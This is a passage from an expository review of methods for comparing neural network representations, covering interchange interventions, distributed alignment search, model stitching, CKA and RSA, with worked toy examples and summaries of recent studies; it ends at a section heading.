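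An interchange intervention is more informative, because it replaces a value with one the network produced on another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, x + y + z, and we suspect some place in its middle layer holds x + y. We run it on 1, 2, 3 (the base input) and separately on 4, 5, 6 (the source input). Then we run it on the base input again, but overwrite that place with its activations from the source run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that nothing downstream uses the place, 9 would suggest that it holds only x, and 15 would suggest that it already holds the whole sum.

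Geiger and colleagues also construct an adding network in which a probe can read x + y perfectly from one unit. Swapping other values into that unit never changes the output, because the output copies a different unit.

To generalise from one variable to a whole algorithm, we need an alignment map, τ, that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the following holds for every input x and every intervention i that the map covers:

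τ(Run(network, x, i)) = Run(algorithm, τ(x), τ(i))

On the left, we intervene in the network, let it finish, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the input and the intervention first, and then run the algorithm. Both routes must give the same result. The map can discard detail. In one example from Geiger, Harding and Icard, two units compare inputs a and b. One computes the larger of 0 and a − b, and the other computes the larger of 0 and b − a. The two units are equal only when the inputs match, so the map translates equal units as "same" and discards everything else about them.

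Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how closely a trained network fits an algorithm, since the fit is rarely perfect. It is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues used such swaps to compare two networks on a difficult test of logical inference between sentences. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the answers right, and an older kind of recurrent network got 46%. They found that the BERT-based network partly followed the structure of a logical algorithm for the task, but found no such structure in the recurrent network.

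Because IIA is an average, a score of 0.8 might mean that swaps fail occasionally on all kinds of inputs, or that they always work among most inputs and never work for the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a way to distinguish these cases. The method links two inputs only if swapping works in both directions, then looks for groups in which at least 98% of the possible links are present. The hypothesised variable accounts for what the network does within such a group, but the network may be using something else on inputs outside it.

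### Finding the direction to swap

An interchange intervention has to target some part of a network's activations, and that part often isn't a set of neurons. Suppose a network's middle layer has two neurons, which together store two numbers, x and y, each either 1 or −1. The network stores x along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2 and y along v = (1, −1)/√2, so the layer's activation vector is h = xu + yv. The network outputs the sign of x.

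A base input with x = 1 and y = 1 gives h = (√2, 0), and a source input with x = −1 and y = 1 gives h = (0, −√2). We can try four swaps on the base input.

| What we take from the source | New activation vector | New x | New y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinate along u | (0, −√2) | −1 | 1 | Negative |
| The coordinate along v | (√2, 0) | 1 | 1 | Positive |
| The first neuron | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | No verdict |
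| The second neuron | (√2, −√2) | 0 | 2 | No verdict |

Swapping the u-coordinate flips the output, as it should if that coordinate holds x. Swapping only the first neuron gives (0, 0), which has no sign and never occurs in the network without intervention. Each neuron mixes half of x with half of y, so swapping one neuron corrupts both values.

The four possible inputs give sixteen pairs of base and source. Over all sixteen, the u-coordinate has an IIA of 1 as the location of x. Each single neuron has an IIA of 0.5 if we count "no verdict" as a failure. The v-coordinate, which does not affect the output, also has an IIA of 0.5. An irrelevant swap leaves the base answer in place, and that answer matches the prediction half of the time. An IIA of 0.5 on a task with two balanced answers is therefore no evidence that the variable is located in the swapped component.

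Swapping both neurons would also give an IIA of 1, since it replaces the entire state. The network's output ignores y, so IIA can't show whether a swap left y unchanged. This is one reason researchers report the size of the part they swapped as well as the score.

In general, let Q be an orthogonal transformation that turns the activation vector so that the variable we want lies along its own coordinates. Let D be a matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the others to zero, and let I be the identity matrix. The intervention is then:

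h′ = Q⁻¹((I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source)

Reading the formula from right to left, we rotate both vectors, take the chosen coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotate the result back so that the network can use it. In the example, the rows of Q are u and v, so the rotated base is (1, 1) and the rotated source is (−1, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source gives (−1, 1), and rotating back gives (0, −√2), as in the table.

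Rotation leaves similarity geometry unchanged, so the similarity test cannot distinguish u from the other directions in the plane. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds u. The researcher writes down an algorithm, uses it to work out the right output for many swaps, and adjusts Q by gradient descent until the network's outputs after those swaps match. The network's weights stay fixed. The researcher can then test the alignment on new swaps that were not used to fit Q.

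Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained on a version of the matching game, with random vectors in place of shapes and faces. The network solved the game perfectly. In its first layer, DAS found directions for both variables, "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", with an IIA of up to 1.00. They also tested alignments with whole groups of neurons. The best one found by brute force scored 0.60, and the alignment closest to the DAS solution scored 0.73. Without rotation, we would have concluded that the network wasn't using the algorithm.

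They also tested a rival algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object. This would also solve the game, since the later steps could do all the comparing, but its IIA stayed near 0.5. They then searched the directions that encoded "the first pair matches" for a smaller part that encoded the first object's identity, and again got about 0.5. So the network seems to have a variable for whether the two objects match, and not just a record of the objects.

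In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when a single word has changed, such as "taxi" to "car". DAS again reached a perfect IIA, finding directions that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second. Unlike in the first experiment, they could split those directions into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 or 0.98. The directions therefore stored the identities of the two words, which later layers could compare, rather than a concept of entailment. If another network had the same perfect IIA for entailment, a researcher who didn't try to split the directions might credit both networks with a concept that only one of them had.

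A flexible search can also find structure that training didn't create. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance at the matching game. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the middle layer was far larger than the sixteen-number input. With enough random directions to choose from, some will change the output in the right way. A later proof extends this result much further, to alignment maps that need not be rotations.

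Researchers have extended the method beyond small networks. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with scaling it to large language models in 2023. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, uses a version that finds only a few directions instead of rotating the whole space.

### Stitching two networks together

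DAS compares a network with an algorithm that someone has written down. If two networks both match the algorithm, they share its variables in that sense. Often, though, nobody knows what algorithm to write down, or we also want to know whether the two networks encode the variables in compatible ways. In those cases, we can try moving activity from one network to the other.

Model stitching, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed in 2015, is the simplest way to do this. We join the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver) with a small map T, usually linear, and train only T. If h₁ is the sender's activation vector at the cut and f₂ is the receiver's late layers, the stitched network computes f₂(T(h₁)). If it performs as well as the original receiver, researchers usually count the two representations as functionally similar.

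Stitching can succeed even when the sender doesn't use the information it supplies, although it seems to test causal role because one network's activity has to function inside the other. Suppose that, in two networks from the toy example's family, the sender stores x and y and outputs the sign of x, while the receiver outputs the sign of y. A stitch can carry y from the sender's v-coordinate to the receiver, and the stitched network will be right every time, even though the sender never used y.

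Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, found that stitching can succeed even when the sender has no information about the receiver's task. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to read handwritten digits in greyscale. The digit network was right 99.0% of the time on its own task. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network to turn each colour into one of the ten digit labels. The combination was right 100% of the time wherever they joined the two networks, even though none of the images it was given contained a digit.

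They then replaced the sending network with ten clusters of random vectors, one for each class. Stitched into a digit network, these reached 100% accuracy. Clustered noise also reached 100% in a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the stitch came late enough, but accuracy was under 5% when it came before the first main block of layers. They also stitched a network trained on ImageNet into one trained to recognise birds by their songs, using photographs from only ten ImageNet classes to train and test the stitch. When joined just before the final layer, the combined network reached 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task.

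In one experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a digit network in two and stitched it to itself so that it labelled each 7 as an 8, each 8 as a 9, and so on. This also worked well, especially in the later layers. The usual interpretation of a successful stitch would imply that the network's representation of a 7 does the job of its representation of an 8.

Their explanation is that stitching mostly detects whether the sender's activation vectors fall into well-separated clusters. A linear map can send each cluster to a point where the receiver outputs the desired label, whatever the clusters represent. Stitching accuracy fell when they added more noise to the artificial clusters and the clusters began to overlap. Some of these experiments train the stitch on a task that the receiver never learned, which isn't how researchers normally use the method. But stitching also failed to distinguish colour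 from shape in a more ordinary setting, where every digit had its own background colour and either cue was enough to solve the task.

A failed stitch is also weak evidence, because the training may have missed a map that exists. Earlier work had already shown signs that the method behaved oddly. Smith and colleagues recount that Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy when they fed the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another.

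Grant gives two reasons for the problem. First, the stitch can use any information in the sender's activation vector, including information that the sender itself doesn't use. Second, because the stitch replaces the receiver's whole vector, it needs to find only one workable state for each output. The receiver's own vectors for different pictures of a 7 vary in many ways, but the stitch can ignore this variation. We can therefore learn little about whether two systems share a concept from a stitch that produces the right outputs.

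*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues, in reply to Smith and colleagues, that the problem is how people train the stitch. Standard stitching ignores which changes to an input leave each network's answer the same. For example, a change of colour should not affect the answer of a network that reads shapes. Matching only the final outputs is too lenient, but matching activation vectors at the join is too strict, because it penalises differences that the later layers would discard. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitch so that the receiver also passes through its usual internal states on the way to the output.

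### Swaps within and between networks

Grant's own remedy, Model Alignment Search (MAS), combines stitching with DAS. Each network gets its own learned rotation, with an overall scale, and MAS swaps only the part of the rotated vector that is supposed to hold the shared variable. To move that part from network j to network i, it computes:

h′ = Qᵢ⁻¹((I − D)Qᵢhᵢ + D Qⱼhⱼ)

This is the DAS formula with two rotations instead of one. The part of network i's vector outside the chosen coordinates is unchanged, so the transplanted value has to work alongside the rest of that vector. MAS trains the rotations on swaps in both directions between networks, and also on swaps within each network, where i and j are the same. The within-network swaps push each rotation to separate what drives behaviour from what doesn't, because the alignment loses accuracy if a value works in the other network but not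 in its own. MAS also needs only one rotation per network, so five networks need five rotations, whereas stitching in every direction needs twenty maps.

Most of Grant's experiments use networks that count. In the main task, a network reads a sequence of symbols, each standing for an object of one of three kinds, and then a signal to respond. It has to produce one response for each of the 1 to 20 objects and then stop. A swap might replace the count in a network that has read three objects with the count from a network that has read seven. If the swap works and the signal comes next, the first network should respond seven times. All the networks had reached more than 99.99% accuracy on their tasks before Grant compared them. Grant fitted the rotations on 10,000 swaps, tested them on others, and reported the IIA for the worse direction of transfer.

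Grant first compared recurrent networks that had the same design but started from different random weights. (A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a single hidden vector forward.) MAS could transfer behaviour between them well, using either their hidden vectors or their embeddings, which are the vectors that stand for the input symbols. RSA gave the embeddings a low score compared with the hidden vectors, partly because Grant computed it with Spearman's correlation. With Pearson's correlation, the score rose almost to its maximum. The networks' geometries were therefore similar, but someone relying on one standard version of RSA could have missed the close match.

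For transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, RSA and CKA instead suggested more similarity to the hidden vectors of recurrent networks than the swaps supported. Earlier work had found that transformers solve this task without keeping a running count, and instead recount from the sequence at every step. A transformer's hidden vector may therefore reflect the count just as a recurrent network's does, but replacing that vector has no effect on the count at the next step.

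A transformer gives the right number of responses every time, so it seems too strong to say that it lacks the concept of how many objects there were. It does lack a variable that carries the number from one step to the next. Grant has a version of MAS that can transfer information from networks without such a variable by swapping vectors at every step up to some point. A low score from a swap at a single step rules out a shared variable only at that place and time, so other places may still be worth trying.

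Grant also varied how many dimensions each method could use. For recurrent networks on the counting task, DAS and MAS could fit the information that drives behaviour into about 4 of the 128 dimensions. Stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 map, which restricts everything passed from one network to the other to a plane. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a successful stitch reproduces the receiver's own way of representing the task, and fits better with the two freedoms that Grant describes.

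Another set of experiments tested whether networks that learn different tasks encode numbers in the same way. In one task, the network had to divide the number of objects by four and respond as many times as the remainder. In another, it had to round the number to the nearest multiple of three. DAS found a single number variable in the recurrent networks for each of these tasks and for plain counting. But when Grant used MAS to move numbers from the plain-counting networks to the others, transfer was worse than the DAS results would predict if the codes were the same. All of these networks have a variable for number if the test is whether they match an abstract algorithm, but they don't quite share it if the test is whether they can exchange values through a rotation.

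Grant got more detailed results from networks that do arithmetic, which track both the running total and the number of operations remaining. The count from the plain-counting networks aligned well with the number of operations remaining, but less well with the running total. Much of this difference came from the range of values, since the running total could go up to 20 and the number of operations only to 10. When Grant used only totals from 1 to 10, the alignment was much better, though still not as good as for the operations. Grant suggests that the networks may use one kind of code for numbers that go up or down by one and another for sums.

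The one trial of MAS on a larger model used a small DeepSeek language model. Grant trained some copies further on toxic text and others on nontoxic text, then measured how well activity from one copy could make another produce its words. Toxic models transferred better to other toxic models than to nontoxic ones, but Grant found no significant difference for the nontoxic models. In this trial, comparing a model with known harmful examples looks more useful for identifying harmful models than comparing it with harmless ones, but Grant tested only one model and one kind of harm.

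### When one system is out of reach

In many brains, neuroscientists can record activity but can't freely replace one pattern with another. Grant designed a variant of MAS for this situation, called CLMAS, and tested it on pairs of counting networks, treating one network in each pair as if it were a brain.

Swaps into the accessible network can proceed as usual, since they require only recordings from the inaccessible one. Swaps in the opposite direction are harder because we can't observe what the inaccessible network does with a transplanted value. CLMAS uses old recordings as a substitute. Suppose a swap is supposed to leave the inaccessible network with a count of five. The recordings probably include a vector from a moment when its count was five. CLMAS trains the rotations so that the vector it would have inserted is close to the recorded one in both distance and direction.

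Grant then lifted the restriction and tested the swaps. CLMAS did best of the methods compared at transferring behaviour into the network it hadn't been able to alter, and it matched ordinary MAS in the accessible direction. Training on the accessible direction alone had not produced rotations that worked in both directions. CLMAS also did better than a stitch trained only to match recorded vectors.

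The restriction would be harder to lift with a real brain. A researcher would still need to stimulate the brain, perhaps by controlling neurons with light, to confirm that the rotation had found activity that plays a causal role. CLMAS might avoid the much larger number of interventions needed to find the rotation. Its recorded vectors are labeled with the count, so the researcher has to know in advance which variable to look for.

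### Comparing algorithms without naming them

Most of these methods begin with a hypothesis about a variable. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to establish whether two networks use the same algorithm without first specifying the algorithm. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if any network that implements one also implements the other.

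Since we can't list every such network, their method, Congruity, generates a sample by intervention. It takes a network and alters parts that have no effect on its performance of the task. The altered versions should still use the original algorithm, because nothing that the behaviour depends on has changed. Congruity then measures whether the network's activations are closer to those of its own altered version or to those of the second network, and does the same starting from the second network. If the two networks use the same algorithm, the altered version should be the closer one only about half the time. If p is the share of comparisons in which it is closer, the score is:

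Congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

The score is 1 when p is one half, and 0 when each network is always closer to its own altered version.

Sun and Toneva tested this on the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 transformers for each. Pairs of transformers with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. So the score seems to reflect whether two algorithms are related, as well as whether they are the same.

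Sun and Toneva also tried the method on language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Other researchers had found that two sizes of GPT-2 use one circuit (the set of internal parts responsible for a behaviour) for this task and that the Pythia models use another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, across models from 85 million to nearly 3 billion parameters. Two of the Pythia models looked more like a GPT-2 model than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why. If results like this hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a much larger one.

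Congruity combines ideas from both tests. It uses interventions to determine which altered networks count as the same, but it compares networks with a similarity score. The score measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, so stretching the activations can change their similarity geometry without lowering the score. Sun and Toneva prove that the difference between two algorithms can't exceed the distance between the networks' representations plus other terms. Two of these terms measure how much the representations can vary among networks that use the same algorithm. If we describe an algorithm very abstractly, many different networks count as implementing it, so these terms become large and close representations no longer guarantee much about the algorithm.

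For the language models, the method also depended on earlier work that had located the circuits, since Sun and Toneva had to know which parts they could alter safely. The Congruity score applies to a whole task, so a low score would not rule out that two networks share a particular concept. In the sentence about John and Mary, for example, both networks might have a variable for which name has appeared only once but use it in different sequences of steps.

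## Networks in which geometry and function come apart

Two networks with only two hidden units each can have a high RSA or CKA score while performing different computations, or a very low score while performing the same one. Researchers nevertheless often conclude from a high score that two systems compute in similar ways.

### Three small networks

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, a and b, each either 1 or −1. Networks A and B both turn an input into the activation vector (10a, b), but A outputs a and B outputs b. Network C has the activation vector (a, 10b) and outputs a.

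| Network | Activation vector | Output | Linear CKA with A | Inputs on which it gives A's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10a, b) | a | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| B | (10a, b) | b | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| C | (a, 10b) | a | 0.02 | 4 of 4 |

A and B have identical activation vectors, so their CKA is 1, but their outputs match only when a equals b. A and C always give the same output. To find their CKA, let X hold A's activations and Y hold C's, with one row per input. Every column already averages zero, so centring changes nothing. Over the four inputs, a² and b² each add up to 4 and ab adds up to 0, which gives:

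XᵀX = diag(400, 4), YᵀY = diag(4, 400), YᵀX = diag(40, 40)

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖) = (40² + 40²) / (400² + 4²) = 3,200 / 160,016 ≈ 0.02

Here diag(400, 4) means a matrix with 400 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

RSA does no better. In A, two inputs that differ only in a are 20 units apart, and two that differ only in b are 2 units apart. In C, these distances are swapped. With Euclidean distances, the RSA score for A and C is 0.5 using Spearman's correlation and about −0.5 using Pearson's.

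Interchange interventions group the networks differently. If we replace the value of the component that holds a with its value from an input where a has the opposite sign, the output flips in A and C but not in B.

Canonical correlation analysis ignores stretches, so it gives A and C a perfect score, but it also gives A and B a perfect score. Any measure that uses only activation vectors has the same problem, because it must score A against B exactly as it scores A against a copy of itself.

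Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related result about training. Suppose two tasks share an encoder (the layers that turn an input into an activation vector) and differ only in their labels. One task sorts photographs into cats and dogs using the first two output units, and the other sorts them into indoor and outdoor scenes using the last two. For a given photograph, the errors at the four output units might be (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0) on the first task and (0, 0, 0.3, −0.3) on the second. Training changes the final layer's weights in proportion to the activation vector times the error vector. The two error vectors have a dot product of zero, so the tasks change the weights in perpendicular directions. Because the activation vectors are identical, no measure computed from representations alone can distinguish the tasks.

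Sweeney also tested this on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the words that stood for the labels. Sweeney wanted to predict which task's training would transfer best to another. Activation similarity identified the best source task 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the errors identified it 66.7% of the time.

The theorem is about how a final layer would change in training, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative. A defender of CKA could also say that its result for A and B is correct, because their hidden layers are the same. The networks differ only in what the next layer does, which CKA isn't meant to measure.

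### What CKA does compare

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) develop this defence in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They accept that similar geometry may imply little about whether two systems perform similar functions. But if a linear readout can recover information from a layer, the next layer can probably access it easily too, so it is useful to know whether the same readouts work in both systems.

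To compare two systems in this way, we choose a target, with one number per item. For each system, we find the weights that best recover the target from its activations, with a penalty on large weights. We then measure how well the two readouts agree. Harvey and colleagues prove that if we average this agreement over many unrelated targets and normalise it, we get linear CKA.

This explains the score of 0.02. With this penalty, the best readout of a target z from activations X is proportional to XXᵀz. If the target is a, this gives 400a for network A and only 4a for network C. If the target is b, it gives 4b for A and 400b for C. Any target unrelated to both gives nothing in either network. The average agreement, after normalising, is therefore:

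(400 · 4 + 4 · 400) / (400² + 4²) ≈ 0.02

Both networks hold a and b, but information that is easy to read from one is hard to read from the other. A and C compute the same function only when nothing disturbs them. If we added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every hidden unit, C would get the sign of a wrong about 16% of the time, while A would almost never get it wrong.

The same proof shows why CKA can't distinguish A from B. The average gives equal weight to every direction a target could take, including those that no later layer reads. CKA therefore gives some information about what a later layer could easily use, but not about what it does use. Procrustes distance has a similar interpretation. Harvey and colleagues show that a small distance guarantees that the readouts will be close on average, but a large distance doesn't guarantee they will be far apart.

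### Features that take up little room

Network C was designed to represent the variable it uses only faintly, with no explanation of why a network would do so. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found a similar imbalance in networks that they had not designed to have one. Each network received 32 binary inputs and had to give two answers. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to give both answers perfectly on inputs they hadn't seen.

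In the last hidden layer, both features serve the same function, since the output layer only has to read off one answer for each. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance in the layer's activation vectors and the hard feature only about 5%.

The 2024 experiments also confirmed that the network used both features. For each feature, the researchers took the difference between the typical activation vectors with and without it, and added or subtracted multiples of this difference. Moving activations along the easy feature's direction could flip the easy answer for every input without changing any of the hard answers. Moving them along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard answers without changing the easy ones, unless the change was extremely large. Smaller changes were enough for the hard feature,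 as we would expect if the activations varied less along its direction.

RSA scores depend largely on the easy feature. A network trained on both features looks very similar to one trained only on the easy feature, and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Two networks that compute the same hard features can look less alike than either does to a network that computes only easy ones. The 2024 experiments gave qualitatively similar results with cosine distance, so Euclidean distance's sensitivity to size isn't the only cause.

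Part of the imbalance arises because networks learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other part arises because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking for "at least one, but not both". It can also check for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate variables. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance due to every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared.

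This weakens the case against RSA somewhat. If two networks reach the same answer in different ways, a low score between them may reflect a real difference in computation. The high score between the two-feature network and the easy-only network also reflects a real similarity, since both compute the easy feature, but it doesn't show that they have the rest of their computation in common.

The direction of the bias isn't consistent enough to correct with a simple rule. Ordinary convolutional image networks favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn, over shape. Residual networks, which have extra connections that skip layers, favoured shape in the same task, although they also learned colour first.

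These results also suggest a less interesting explanation for some of the convergence between separately trained systems. The systems may be alike mainly in their easiest features, which dominate the similarity scores whether or not they matter most to what the systems do. Lampinen and colleagues consider this possible, but also think the convergence might reflect real limits on which representations a system can learn.

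Interventions don't avoid the problem entirely, because researchers often choose to intervene on the directions with the most variance. In one of the 2024 networks, keeping only the two directions of greatest variance left the easy answers perfect and the hard answers at chance. Recovering the hard answers required keeping at least four directions. An experimenter who tested only the top two would correctly conclude that the network uses the easy feature, but could miss the hard one.

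### Computing with encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case of the separation between representation and computation. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted value, which decrypts to whatever the ordinary calculation would have produced at that step.

In 2010, Marten van Dijk and colleagues published an encryption scheme simple enough to try with small numbers. Let the secret key be 101. To encrypt a bit m, which is 0 or 1, we choose a small random number r and another random number q, and compute m + 2r + 101q. With r = 3 and q = 7, a 1 becomes 714. With r = 2 and q = 12, a 0 becomes 1,216. To decrypt a number, we divide it by 101. The bit is 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even.

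If we add the two encrypted numbers, we get 1,930. The remainder is 11, which is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, the right answer to "is exactly one of the bits 1?" If we multiply them, we get 868,224. The remainder is 28, which is even, so the result decrypts to 0, the right answer to "are both bits 1?" Enough steps like these can carry out any calculation on bits, although a secure version needs far larger numbers.

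We can learn almost nothing about the bits from the distances between encrypted numbers. With r = 1 and q = 40, a 1 becomes 4,043. The other encrypted 1 is much closer to the encrypted 0 than to 4,043. Two machines with different keys could run the same program step by step yet have unrelated similarity geometries.

An interchange intervention would still work within one machine. If we replace an encrypted bit with the encrypted bit from the same step of another run, the decrypted output changes as we would predict from the program. Moving a bit between machines is harder, because we would have to decrypt it with one key and re-encrypt it with the other, and that operation is not a rotation.

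No one expects ordinary training to produce encryption, and Lampinen and colleagues note that computing this way is too slow for many practical uses. The example shows that a computation can work without a readable geometry, but not how often trained networks lack one.

### Reorganising a network's neurons

Similarity geometry compares items, which are the rows in the table of activations. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) compare the columns, which are neurons. They treat each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to all the items, and call the cloud of points the encoding manifold. The neurons might fall into separate groups, one for each kind of item, or respond to many kinds in overlapping ways.

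To test whether the usual scores would reflect a change in this organisation, Bertram and colleagues trained small networks to read handwritten digits. They trained 20 ordinary networks and 20 with an extra term in the training loss that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit towards the same pattern of responses. The similarity scores in the first four rows below are relative to the ordinary networks.

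| Measure | Ordinary training | With the added loss | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 | No |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 | No |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 | No |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of the neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 | Yes |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 | Yes |
| Attribution entropy, fully connected layer | 5.919 | 5.756 | Yes |
| Attribution overlap, fully connected layer | 0.463 | 0.407 | Yes |
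| Assortativity, second convolutional layer | 0.277 | 0.501 | Yes |

Attribution estimates how much each neuron contributes to an answer. Entropy is higher when the contributions are spread over more neurons, and overlap is higher when different digits rely on the same neurons. Assortativity is higher when neurons that prefer the same digit tend to connect to each other. The added loss therefore produced networks with more separate pathways for each digit, but none of the three usual scores changed significantly.

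Measures that ignore rotation will miss some changes of this kind. A rotation could change the attributions to individual neurons even if the next layer reverses the rotation. Distributed alignment search could then find the same variables with the same causal roles in both versions. So the attribution results show that the neurons are organised differently, but not that the networks share fewer concepts by the causal-role test.

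The difference on blurred digits is better evidence of a difference in function, because it concerns the networks' answers, but it is small. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points averaged over the three heaviest levels of blur, and the difference wasn't significant at any single level. The usual scores also responded somewhat to the added loss. When Bertram and colleagues made that loss five times as strong, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, although the similarity of the neurons fell much further, to 0.284.

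Bertram and colleagues do not claim that their own measure identifies causal circuits, and they agree that RSA and CKA were never meant to show that two networks have the same mechanism. When they compared a random 5% of the neurons recorded from a mouse's retina or primary visual cortex with the full set, RSA and CKA were close to their maximum. A model could therefore score very high against recordings from a brain area while resembling only a small part of it.

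### The choice of stimuli and distances

Two systems can have the same geometry even if they respond to entirely different properties of the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one network to classify ordinary pictures of ten kinds of object. They trained others on the same pictures with a single added pixel whose position indicated the category. These networks learned to rely on the pixel, classifying pictures perfectly with it and little better than chance without it.

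In one version, Dujmović and colleagues chose the ten positions so that the distances between them matched the ordinary network's distances between categories. If that network represented cats near dogs, they put the cat pixel near the dog pixel. On pictures with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. When the positions didn't follow the ordinary network's geometry, the score was much lower.

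They got a similar result with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. A network that relied only on a small white patch matched the monkeys' geometry as closely as a network trained on natural images did. To match human brain scans, they only had to put the pixels for animate things near each other, and the pixels for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies, without copying the brain's geometry. Many features of real pictures probably follow this kind of hierarchy, since cats and dogs resemble each other in colour and texture as well as shape.

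Better stimuli can expose this kind of match. On pictures without the added pixel, every pixel-reading network had a low RSA score with the ordinary network. Dujmović and colleagues recommend using more varied datasets, manipulating one suspected feature at a time, and testing on "controversial" stimuli, for which competing models make different predictions. They say that their results don't discredit RSA itself, and that they don't know whether confounds of this kind explain any published match between networks and brains.

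It is hard to know in advance which stimuli are better. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, studied this with vowels. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel at a point in a plane, and they can be measured from a recording without using any of the models, so they provide an independent standard. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech with this standard in fifteen languages to see whether trained models recovered the arrangement of vowels better than simple spectral features did.

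Khaous and Wisniewski found a gap of 0.0545 between the trained models and the spectral features. Changing which vowels they compared, while keeping the number of vowels the same, changed this gap by an average of 0.146. Increasing the number of vowels from five to twenty-eight changed it by only 0.005. Adding more stimuli therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem, and they could not recognise a harmful selection of vowels without redoing the comparison. The ranking of models held up across these choices, but the ranking of languages didn't.

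The choice of distance measure raises a similar problem. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (Grujičić, 2024) describes a study by Ramírez and colleagues of the fusiform face area, in which people saw faces turned to five different angles. One hypothesis was that each neuron responds most strongly to a single angle, and the other was that neurons respond alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45 degrees to the left and right. The first hypothesis fitted better when Ramírez and colleagues compared the responses using correlation, but they couldn't tell the two apart using Euclidean distance.

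Correlation discards the overall strength of a response, while Euclidean distance includes it. Grujičić argues that choosing between them therefore means guessing which properties of the activity matter to later processing. If the brain ignores overall strength, correlation may be the better choice, but RSA can't establish whether it does.

### How much the constructed cases prove

Many of these examples are artificial. We wouldn't expect ordinary training to add a telltale pixel to every picture or to encrypt a network's activations, and Bertram and colleagues had to add a special loss to reorganise their neurons. Such cases refute the claim that matching geometry guarantees matching computation, but we can't infer from them how often a high score is misleading in practice. The experiments with easy and hard features are more worrying because, although their tasks were artificial, the imbalance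 came from ordinary training.

A defender can also try to repair the comparison by removing the parts of the geometry that are irrelevant to the task. A network can output a however strongly it represents b, which is why A and C can have such different geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, find that in deep linear networks RSA reliably reflects function only when constraints force a unique geometry. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that task-irrelevant geometry can make functionally equivalent networks look arbitrarily different, but that the networks still share a core geometry if the task is hard enough.

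This repair works on the three small networks. If we remove b from A and C, only a is left in each, and their CKA rises from 0.02 to 1. If we remove b from A and a from B, their CKA falls from 1 to 0. But A and B have the same activation vectors, so we can't determine from those vectors alone which feature to remove from each network. We have to examine the output weights, or intervene on the hidden units and see which changes affect the output.

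## What makes geometry and function agree

Networks A and C in the previous section have very different activation vectors but always give the same output, because the task doesn't determine how strongly the hidden layer represents a or b. If something did determine this, networks that compute the same thing would have to arrange their items in the same way, and we could learn more about function from a similarity score. Two recent mathematical theories describe conditions under which this happens. Researchers have also changed a network's geometry to make it more like people's and measured how its abilities changed.

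### The freedom a task leaves

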